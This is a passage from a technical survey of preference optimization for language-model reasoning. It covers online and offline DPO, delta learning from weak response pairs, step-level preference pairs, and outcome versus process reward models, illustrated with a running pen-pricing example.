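where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. They used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Plain DPO on the same first-round pairs reached 61.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%. Combining the two methods in the first round gained 17.5 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

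The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution, divided by its length. For a 200-token solution, this likelihood term pushes the log-probability up with a constant strength of 1/200, or 0.005. The DPO term's push starts ten times as strong, at 0.05, but drops to 0.027 when the implicit rewards differ by 1 and to 0.0018 when they differ by 4. The likelihood term therefore keeps raising the chosen solution's log-probability after the DPO term has largely faded. In the GSM8K runs, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Supervised fine-tuning alone made both the chosen and rejected solutions more likely.

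The term helped more on math than on science questions. After one round, it raised accuracy over plain DPO by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH, and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On MATH, plain DPO left accuracy at 12.4%, just below the starting 12.5%.

The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Pang and colleagues point to the fixed set of problems. As the model improves, more problems yield only correct samples, which can't form a pair, just as a group of only correct samples gives GRPO no training signal. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000. It didn't fall like this on GSM8K, but the researchers had made sampling more random for the last two rounds to try to get enough wrong solutions. The model would presumably rarely make some of those errors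 under the normal settings used in the test, so learning to avoid them would help little.

A second round of training on new samples improved accuracy more than adding pairs from the old model. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while the second round raised it to 78.0%.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Offline DPO trains on pairs collected before training starts, while online DPO samples new pairs from the current policy at every update. The rounds used by Pang and colleagues fall between the two. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the whole range on mathematics. They varied how many updates passed before the model generating the solutions received the policy's latest weights. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used pairs of one correct and one incorrect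 solution.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Fresh pairs raised Math500 scores by about 5 points. The differences among the four methods that used them were mostly within the margin of error, so refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. This is useful because the solutions for those 100 updates can be generated in parallel.

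Fixed pairs go out of date because the policy keeps training against mistakes it no longer makes, while its new mistakes never appear in the data. Fresh sampling also offers some protection against displacement. If probability moves to a new wrong solution, the policy will soon write it, and the answer matcher will mark it incorrect.

This may be why Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from adding the likelihood term to their online and semi-online runs. They note that the chosen solutions' log-probabilities had not fallen much in the first place. The term was crucial in the 2024 experiment, so it may mainly help when pairs stay fixed over thousands of updates, though the two experiments also used very different models.

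Online DPO also has problems. In all the runs with fresh samples, including GRPO, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied during training. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed, solution length could collapse and accuracy suffered, so they updated it along with the sampling model. But updating the reference model can pass on errors if the labels are noisy. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chat preferences with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, and quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third. An answer matcher should reverse fewer labels than that.

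### Changes to the loss since 2025

Much of the recent work on the loss tries to prevent displacement. One approach changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Replacing KL with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, changes how the implicit reward depends on the ratio between policy and reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for f-divergences that keep the derivation tractable without letting the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses go to zero. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint that pushes the policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in absolute terms, not only relative to the reference model.

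In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep the loss but compute each gradient at slightly shifted weights in the output layer, which adds almost no overhead. They build on Ren and Sutherland's result that when training lowers the probability of one response, the model's most confident alternative gains. In the pen problem, if DPO lowers the probability of B in a model that already favours C over A, C gains more than A. In tests on two small models, the method raised the probability of the chosen responses and stopped the most confident response from gaining probability. The tests used summaries and answers to general questions, so they don't show that the method improves reasoning.

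In comparisons on mathematics with fresh pairs, the choice of loss has mattered little. Besides the likelihood term, Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect solution, and they also tried adding this averaged loss to GRPO's. Neither of these two changes affected performance substantially. The choice of which solutions to pair probably matters more than the form of the loss.

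### The implicit reward as a judge

A DPO-trained policy can also score responses it didn't write, since $\hat r$ needs only the log-probabilities from two models. A developer could use it to label new pairs instead of training a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) by training both kinds of scorer on the same preferences, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training source, the two were about equally accurate. On data from other sources, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons between the two, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

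The gap also appeared in training. Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new samples for two more rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit scorer's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit scorer's. They left reasoning and code to future work.

An implicit reward can recognise good responses that its model can't write, so having to do both with the same network doesn't fully explain why implicit rewards do worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. Its implicit reward was right on 99.3% of new pairs, although the model couldn't produce a single correct route.

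They attribute this to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the internal state at the end of a response, which is often similar for two texts with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one phrasing can lower the score of another. In a small test, they trained both to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a few fixed phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model always preferred agreement, while the implicit reward did so only about 2% of the time.

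Changing the subject hurt the implicit reward less than changing the wording did. When Razin, Lin and colleagues trained an implicit and an explicit reward on chat data and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did at least as well as the explicit one. So for reasoning, the larger risk is that an implicit reward trained on one solution will give a low score to the same argument in different words.

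## What a pair of solutions teaches a model

Most preference pairs made for reasoning rank a solution with the right final answer above one with a wrong answer. Experiments since 2025 have found that models can also improve when both answers are wrong, or when the chosen solution is worse than the model's own. These gains suggest that a model learns from more than which final answer is right, though some are small enough to be partly noise.

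### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the gap in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if it already writes better responses than either. They call this delta learning only if imitating the chosen responses fails to help the model being trained, the student, and preference training on the pairs makes the student's responses better than the chosen ones.

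They first tested this by counting the bold section headings in each response, which a program can do. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The pairs taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

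The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained only by imitation. The developers of Tülu 3 had made preference pairs for it from the responses of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge, taking every chosen response from Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original pairs raised it to 63.0.

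That result shows that pairs that take little compute to generate can work, but it is not a clean test of the hypothesis. The 3B model scored 63.1% on the competition problems of MATH and the student only 31.2%, so the student may have learned from better solutions. GSM8K gives a cleaner test because both models that produced the pairs were weaker than the student. They scored 66.2% and 39.2%, and their pairs raised the student's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

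Under size-based labeling, the larger model's response is always labeled as better, whatever it contains. If the larger model writes solution B to the pen problem and the smaller one writes A, the pair teaches a model to prefer the worse solution. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, so roughly one pair in five may have been mislabeled.

Geng and colleagues prove that learning can survive such errors in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of two teachers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher align with the perfect classifier (each is the cosine of an angle, so 1 is perfect). Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, and the student starts to improve if

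$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle u_0,u_\Delta\rangle>0$$

Here $u_0$ is the student's error, the part of its direction perpendicular to the perfect classifier, and $u_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. A student with an alignment of 0.8 classifies 80% of cases correctly, and teachers with alignments of 0.5 and 0.3 classify 67% and 60% correctly. The first term is then 0.072. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually close to zero and the student improves.

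But if the chosen teacher errs in the same direction as the student and the rejected teacher's errors are unrelated, the second term is 0.42 and training makes the student worse. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the proof shows how delta learning can work, but not when it will.

A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairs with a chosen response from the 72B model and a rejected one from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. During that training, both responses became less likely, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Geng and colleagues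 suspect that when even the rejected response is far better than the student's own, making it less likely suppresses good behaviour.

### Does the chosen answer have to be right?

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question for Nemotron-8B, a model that writes long chains of thought. Training it on pairs from two weaker models, with s1-7B's solution preferred over s1-3B's, improved it about as much as training it on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate s1-7B made it worse.

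Lee and colleagues then varied correctness directly. Nemotron-4B wrote solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained the 8B student on pairs from the same problems in all four combinations of right and wrong. The base model scored about 71.1% on mathematics.

| Chosen over rejected | With the pen solutions | Mathematics | Science and theorem questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | A over B, or C over B | 73.0% (highest) | 57.26% |
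| Right over right | A over C, or C over A | in between | 56.72% |
| Wrong over wrong | B over another wrong solution | 71.9% (lowest) | 57.09% |
| Wrong over right | B over A, or B over C | in between | 56.63% |

Models trained on every combination did better than the base model on mathematics, even when the preferred solution had the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but does not dominate it, and that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

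Gaps of about one point could be largely noise. The mathematics score is an unweighted average of seven benchmarks, two of which are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Reliably solving one more AIME problem would raise the average by 0.48 points, so the difference between the best and worst combinations is equivalent to little more than two AIME problems.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary. When the developers evaluated the same models three times, the standard deviation averaged 0.25 points on MATH, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. If each of the seven scores in Lee and colleagues' average varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Chance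 would then be unlikely to produce the 1.9-point gain from right-over-wrong pairs, but it could easily produce the 0.8-point gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs.

That estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which Lee and colleagues do not report. They also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which favours all four trained models over the base model, which had no such selection. The experiment is fair evidence that a pair can help even when the chosen solution has a wrong answer, but weak evidence about how the four combinations rank.

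It is also unclear whether a gap in reasoning quality produced the gains. All the solutions came from one model, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the winner when both solutions in a pair are right or both are wrong. If the choice was random, the average gap in those pairs was zero, and delta learning predicts no gain from them. Geng and colleagues saw the expected pattern in their controls, though the differences were also small. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to a weaker model's raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

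### Five ratings from an AI judge

Lee and colleagues had better evidence for the effect of using a stronger model to write the chosen solutions. They had s1-3B write the rejected solutions throughout and used increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B, to write the chosen ones. All the training problems were mathematical, yet the student's mathematics scores hardly changed, while its science and code scores rose steadily. They think the mathematics scores stayed flat because the student was already good at mathematics.

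To see what had changed in the pairs, they asked another language model, GPT-OSS-120b, to rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality: whether the solution uses the values and constraints given in the problem
- strategy coherence: whether the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence: whether each step follows from the one before
- computational precision: whether the arithmetic and signs are right
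- signal-to-noise: how much of the text is useful work rather than repetition or digression

All five gaps widened as the chosen solutions improved. The gap in step coherence, for example, grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. But the rejected solutions stayed the same, so a wider gap always came with better chosen solutions. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, while the student scores 57.7%. The gains on science may therefore come as much from the knowledge in Nemotron-49B's solutions as from the wider gap.

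For the pen problem, a careful judge would give A top marks throughout. It would mark C down for step coherence, because 12 pens don't make 2 groups of 3. It would mark B down for factuality, because B doesn't account for the price being for three pens. These ratings could rank A above C, which an answer matcher cannot do.

From 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's solution was preferred to s1-3B's, Lee and colleagues selected the 5,000 whose ratings differed most on one quality and trained on those alone. On the harder mathematics benchmarks, training on the full set gave 60%, and training on each selection came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently.

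The ratings don't establish that step coherence is what the model learns from. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have worked as well, since DPO often gains little from more data. The top 1,000 pairs by step coherence and the top 1,000 by strategy coherence overlapped by 87.1%, so comparing those two qualities mostly means comparing the same data. Pairs with a wide gap in step coherence are probably also pairs in which the stronger model was right and the weaker one wrong. No human ratings confirm that the judge measured five separate qualities rather than one general impression.

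### Olmo 3's preference stage

*Olmo 3* used preference pairs because imitation had stopped improving its 7-billion-parameter model. The model had already learned from about 2.3 million examples, many with long chains of thought, and training it to imitate more reasoning by Qwen3-32B lowered its scores on all ten benchmarks in the comparison. *Olmo 3* then used the same Qwen3-32B responses as the chosen side of preference pairs, with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

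| Model | Average of ten | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 79.7 |
| More imitation | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

The gains in competition mathematics and code (LiveCodeBench) are far larger than the noise in those benchmarks. Both methods lowered performance on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The developers suggest that imitation failed because Qwen3-32B's responses were weaker than the examples the model had already seen. But Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the student. The experiment therefore shows that responses can be harmful to imitate and still useful as the better response in a pair, but it does not show that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its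 own.

The preference stage also helped the reinforcement learning that followed. Over 1,000 steps, a model that had skipped DPO improved from 70.1 to 71.9 and one trained with DPO improved from 72.7 to 74.1, so the DPO model's lead went from 2.6 points to 2.2. These are single runs, and about a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the benchmarks for which the developers measured variation. On AIME 2025, the lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. The DPO model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct samples to reward.

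The developers found another sign that the gap matters while building a version of the model without long chains of thought. They started from an older method in which GPT judges ranked responses from a pool of models. Switching to stronger models and a stronger judge brought no improvement, apparently because nearly all the responses were now good. The method worked once they included weak models in every pool and used the worst response as the rejected one.

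### When a pair reveals only who wrote it

The developers of Nemotron-Cascade had the stronger model write the rejected responses so that their reward model wouldn't learn to reward polish. A student trained with DPO on pairs from two fixed models can take a similar shortcut, because features of the models' style predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the accuracy of a guess based on one such feature, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have it:

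$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the stronger model puts its answer in a box 90% of the time and the weaker one 30%, a reward model can pick the chosen response 80% of the time from the box alone. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut.

Curci and colleagues compared pairs from two fixed models with pairs that an AI judge had ranked from a larger pool. The judged pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Yet students trained on fixed pairs were better at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses. For one pair of generators, a simple classifier using only formatting features, not length, perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses on GSM8K problems. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three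 of four students, but they still scored well below students trained on judged pairs.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on responses from a fixed pair of models and matched the results of training on judged data. Curci and colleagues trained only small instruction-following models, so their results may not carry over to long chains of thought. Olmo 3 improved when trained to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, a pairing that Curci and colleagues also tested. But some of what it learned may be style too. Its developers note that larger models write longer responses and that DPO trains the student to do the same, which they found useful for reasoning. They limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses only in chat data for the version without long chains of thought.

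### Pairs that split at the first error

One way to keep style out of a pair is to make the two responses identical up to the point where one goes wrong. Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024) does this. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the pair shares a problem $x$ and a series of correct steps $s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}$. The chosen response is a correct next step $s_k^+$, and the rejected one is the incorrect step $s_k^-$. The loss is the DPO loss with the shared steps added to the prompt, so text after step $k$ doesn't affect it. If A is the chosen solution and C the rejected one, ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of C's last words, "so the total is 8", even though they are true. A step-level pair contains only "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" and "12 pens make 2 groups". To correct B, the developer would pair the same correct first step with "12 times 2 is 24". *Full-Step-DPO* trains on every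 step rather than only the first wrong one, using rewards from a model that scores steps.

The value of such pairs depends on how the developer finds the error. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Step-DPO uses stronger language models to find it, while other methods explore a tree of possible continuations and pair steps of high estimated value with steps of low estimated value. When *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced Step-DPO for comparison, it counted a step as correct if completions sampled from that point led to the right final answer.

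Labels based on completions can fail on solution C. In our example, the model writes only A, B or C, so whenever it begins with "12 pens make 2 groups", it then makes the second error and reaches 8. The false first step therefore looks as good as the true one. Unless its two errors usually occur together, a real model would sometimes continue correctly from "2 groups" and reach 4 dollars, which would expose the mistake.

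*GPO* (2025) analyzes training on such labels in terms of a step's advantage, which is how much the step raises the expected reward above the average for that point in the solution. It proves that if advantages determine the preferences and both steps come from the reference model, the best policy imitates the reference model's steps with weights of $e^{\text{advantage}/\beta}$. In the pen problem, the chance of success is 0.3 at the start and 1 after the first step of either A or C, so both steps have an advantage of 0.7, while B's has −0.3. With $\beta=1$, the resulting policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.36, 0.46 and 0.18, the same as when an answer matcher rewarded whole solutions. Splitting the pair adds nothing here because the label still depends only on the final answer.

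*CPL* (2024) accepts that searching for the first error may give more accurate preferences, but raises a different objection, that the search explores too few possible lines of reasoning. *CPL* therefore also gives DPO an estimate of how much better one step is than the other.

Developers can also create the wrong step themselves. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) took correct solutions from GSM8K and replaced each digit in a step with a random one, so that "4 groups of 3" might become "7 groups of 9". DPO on these pairs raised Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.4%, after imitation alone, to 58.9%. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 35.0%, or 11 more correct answers out of 254. Training on nearly identical pairs can make the chosen text less likely, but here the text that a pair shares after a changed digit stops at the end of the step,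 which may limit the damage. The comparison was with imitation, not with DPO on whole solutions, so it doesn't show that splitting the solutions caused the gain. Random digits are also a poor substitute for C's first step, a mistake that a model might really make.

### Pairs labelled by running code

For programming problems, tests can show which solution is better, but many problems come without tests. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) used language models to create the tests. A model generates inputs for the problem. A model then writes many candidate programs, and a computer runs each one on every input. The most common output for each input becomes the expected output.

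Some of these tests will be wrong, so a chosen program only has to pass a set share of them and beat the rejected program by a set margin. In mathematics, the most common final answer or a stronger model's answer replaces the tests. Using both sources in turn, Jiao and colleagues raised Mathstral-7B from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH. The same approach raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 21.1% to 24.6% on LiveCodeBench.

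Majority voting fails on problems that the model usually gets wrong. A model that writes B 70% of the time will give 24 as the majority answer in 81% of sets of eight samples, and B will then be the preferred solution in pairs with A or C. Jiao and colleagues got better results when they trained on the stronger model's labels first and then on majority votes, when the student's majority answers would have been more reliable.

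Testing on several inputs can catch an error that a single answer doesn't reveal. Suppose a shop sells pens only in packs of three, and each solution is rewritten as a program that calculates the cost of the full packs in $n$ pens. A's program divides $n$ by 3, rounds down and multiplies by 2. C's program divides $n$ by 6, rounds down and multiplies by 4. Both return 8 for 12 pens, but for 9 pens A's returns 6 and C's returns 4. A test with 9 pens therefore produces a pair with A above C, without a judge having to read the reasoning. Tests with only 6, 12 and 18 pens would miss the error.

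Running code can also produce the rejected response. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, worked on puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. They altered the program that solves a puzzle, for instance by reversing part of its rule, and used the output as a plausible wrong answer. They also made wrong answers by shifting or distorting the correct grid. DPO raised the scores of a small Qwen3 model by 0.75 to 4.3 points over imitation alone across six benchmarks, counting only the best of several methods for each. On the two main benchmarks, the simple distortions were enough to reach the best reported scores. For another model, Minitron-8B, three of the four kinds of distortion lowered the score on the harder of those two.

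## Scoring the final answer and scoring each step

Splitting a preference pair at the first error requires a person or a program to find that error. Developers can train a reward model to find it. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step.

### Definitions and losses

The reward models that developers fit to preference pairs are already outcome reward models, since they give each response a single number. In mathematics, developers more often train a classifier. They sample solutions, check the final answers with a program and train the model to output the probability $p=R(x,y)$ that solution $y$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer. If the label $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

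$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORM}}=-z\log p-(1-z)\log(1-p)$$

A process reward model reads the solution up to step $s_t$ and outputs a probability $p_t=R(x,s_1,\dots,s_t)$. With a label $z_t$ for each of the $n$ steps, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[z_t\log p_t+(1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

An answer matcher labels solution C as 1, so an outcome model that scores C at 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105. Anyone who reads the steps will label "12 pens make 2 groups" as 0, so a process model that scores this step at 0.9 has a loss of 2.303. Both scores are probabilities, so unlike Bradley–Terry scores, they have a fixed zero point, and a developer can apply one threshold to every problem.

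In practice the two kinds overlap. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained their outcome model to predict the final result after every token, using the same label throughout the solution. This eventually worked better than predicting it only at the end. Such a model scores every step, though its labels come only from final answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore separates the type of reward model from the type of supervision, since developers can train either type of model on either kind of data.

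### A correct step and a promising step

A high step score can mean "this step is correct" or "from here, the answer will probably be right". The second meaning is the step's value:

$$v_t=P(\text{the final answer is right}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

where some particular policy writes the rest of the solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a process reward model should judge correctness, and call a model that predicts success a value model. By that standard, many published process reward models are really value models.

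Solution C shows how the two meanings differ. Its first step is false, but in our example every completion from it reaches 8, so its value is 1.

A correct step can also have a value of 0. "Each pen costs about 0.67 dollars" is true, but if the policy always continues by multiplying 0.67 by 12, it answers 8.04 and the answer matcher rejects it. The same step would have a high value under a policy that accounted for the rounding, because a step's value, unlike its correctness, depends on which policy finishes the solution.

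Judging whether a step is correct requires some conventions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", which could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Counting steps that must be undone partly brings back the second meaning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used three labels, and annotators marked a sound, easily checked step as neutral if it made no progress.

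Steps after the first error are even harder to score. The last line of C, "so the total is 8", comes after an error but follows correctly from two groups at 4 dollars each. Uesato and colleagues label every step after a major mistake as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues train only on steps up to the first error.

### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label the individual steps of solutions. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, nearly all from the competition dataset MATH. Annotators knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

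Most of the solutions the annotators saw had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, so each of these had to contain an error the model had missed. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the annotators, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. But only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, so the annotators probably saw few like C.

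Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces the annotators with a count. As Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a language model continues the solution from step $t$ to a final answer $k$ times, and a program checks the answers:

$$c_t=\frac{\text{number of completions from step } t \text{ with the right answer}}{k}$$

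This fraction estimates the step's value. A developer can use it directly, as a soft label, or convert it to a hard label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. With eight completions and invented counts, three possible first steps for the pen problem might get these labels:

| First step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
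| "12 pens make 2 groups" | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | No |
| "Each pen costs about 0.67 dollars" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the three hard labels are wrong as judgements of correctness. Chance adds further errors, because on difficult problems all eight completions will often fail even from a correct step, which then gets a 0.

Counting also requires generating many completions. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per question and 8 completions per step, or 720 completions per question if each solution has six steps.

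OmegaPRM, a method Luo and colleagues developed at Google, needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find the first error. It samples completions from the midpoint of a solution suspected of containing an error. If any completion reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half. It keeps halving the remaining part until one step is left. With eight completions per check, a 16-step solution needs four checks and 32 completions, compared with 128 for checking every step.

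The search relies on completions succeeding when they start before the first error and failing when they start after it. A completion that recovers from an error, or cancels it as C does, sends the search into the wrong half. OmegaPRM also stores its completions in a tree and starts later searches from them, giving priority to wrong solutions that branch off where most completions succeed. This produced over 1.5 million step labels with no human annotation.

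A developer can instead ask a language model to read the solution and judge each step. Unlike counting, this aims at correctness.

### Last, minimum or product

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so a developer has to combine the step scores. The usual choices are the last score, the lowest score and the product of all scores. Here are invented scores for C and for two versions of A, one written in three steps and one in six smaller ones:

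| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in three steps | 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| A in six steps | 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.30, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

C ranks first by the last score, the six-step version of A by the minimum, and the three-step version by the product.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues label steps only up to the first error, so each score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The product of the scores then estimates the chance that every step is correct. If each score instead estimates the chance that all steps so far are correct, as with the labels of Uesato and colleagues, the last score is already the estimate for the whole solution. The last score is also the natural choice for a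 value model, because it takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the values would count the same doubt several times.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when choosing among eight samples. The last score worked best for models trained on completion counts, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a language model. The choice hardly mattered for the large model that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels: choosing by the product solved 78.2% of test problems, and choosing by the minimum solved 77.6%. Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

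### Choosing among samples, 2021 to 2023

Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K and trained the first well-known outcome model for it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. At test time, they used the reward model, which they called a verifier, to choose among 100 new solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that generated one solution per problem.

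The verifier may have relied on fairly crude signs of quality. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which Cobbe and colleagues take as a hint that the verifier was not checking solutions thoroughly. Accuracy also fell with more than about 400 samples, when the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of reward model on GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by a weighted vote over these solutions, with weights from the reward model. For each method, people then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

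| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models cut step errors by more than half. They differ by about two solutions in 200, far less than the disagreement among raters. The outcome model's step-error rate is 0.6% if both raters have to report an error and 8.3% if one report is enough. The setup also makes similar results more likely, because the process model started from the outcome model's weights and learned from only 1,560 marked solutions.

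Somewhat unexpectedly, the outcome model's scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. On easy sums, recognising sound steps may be the simplest way to predict a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

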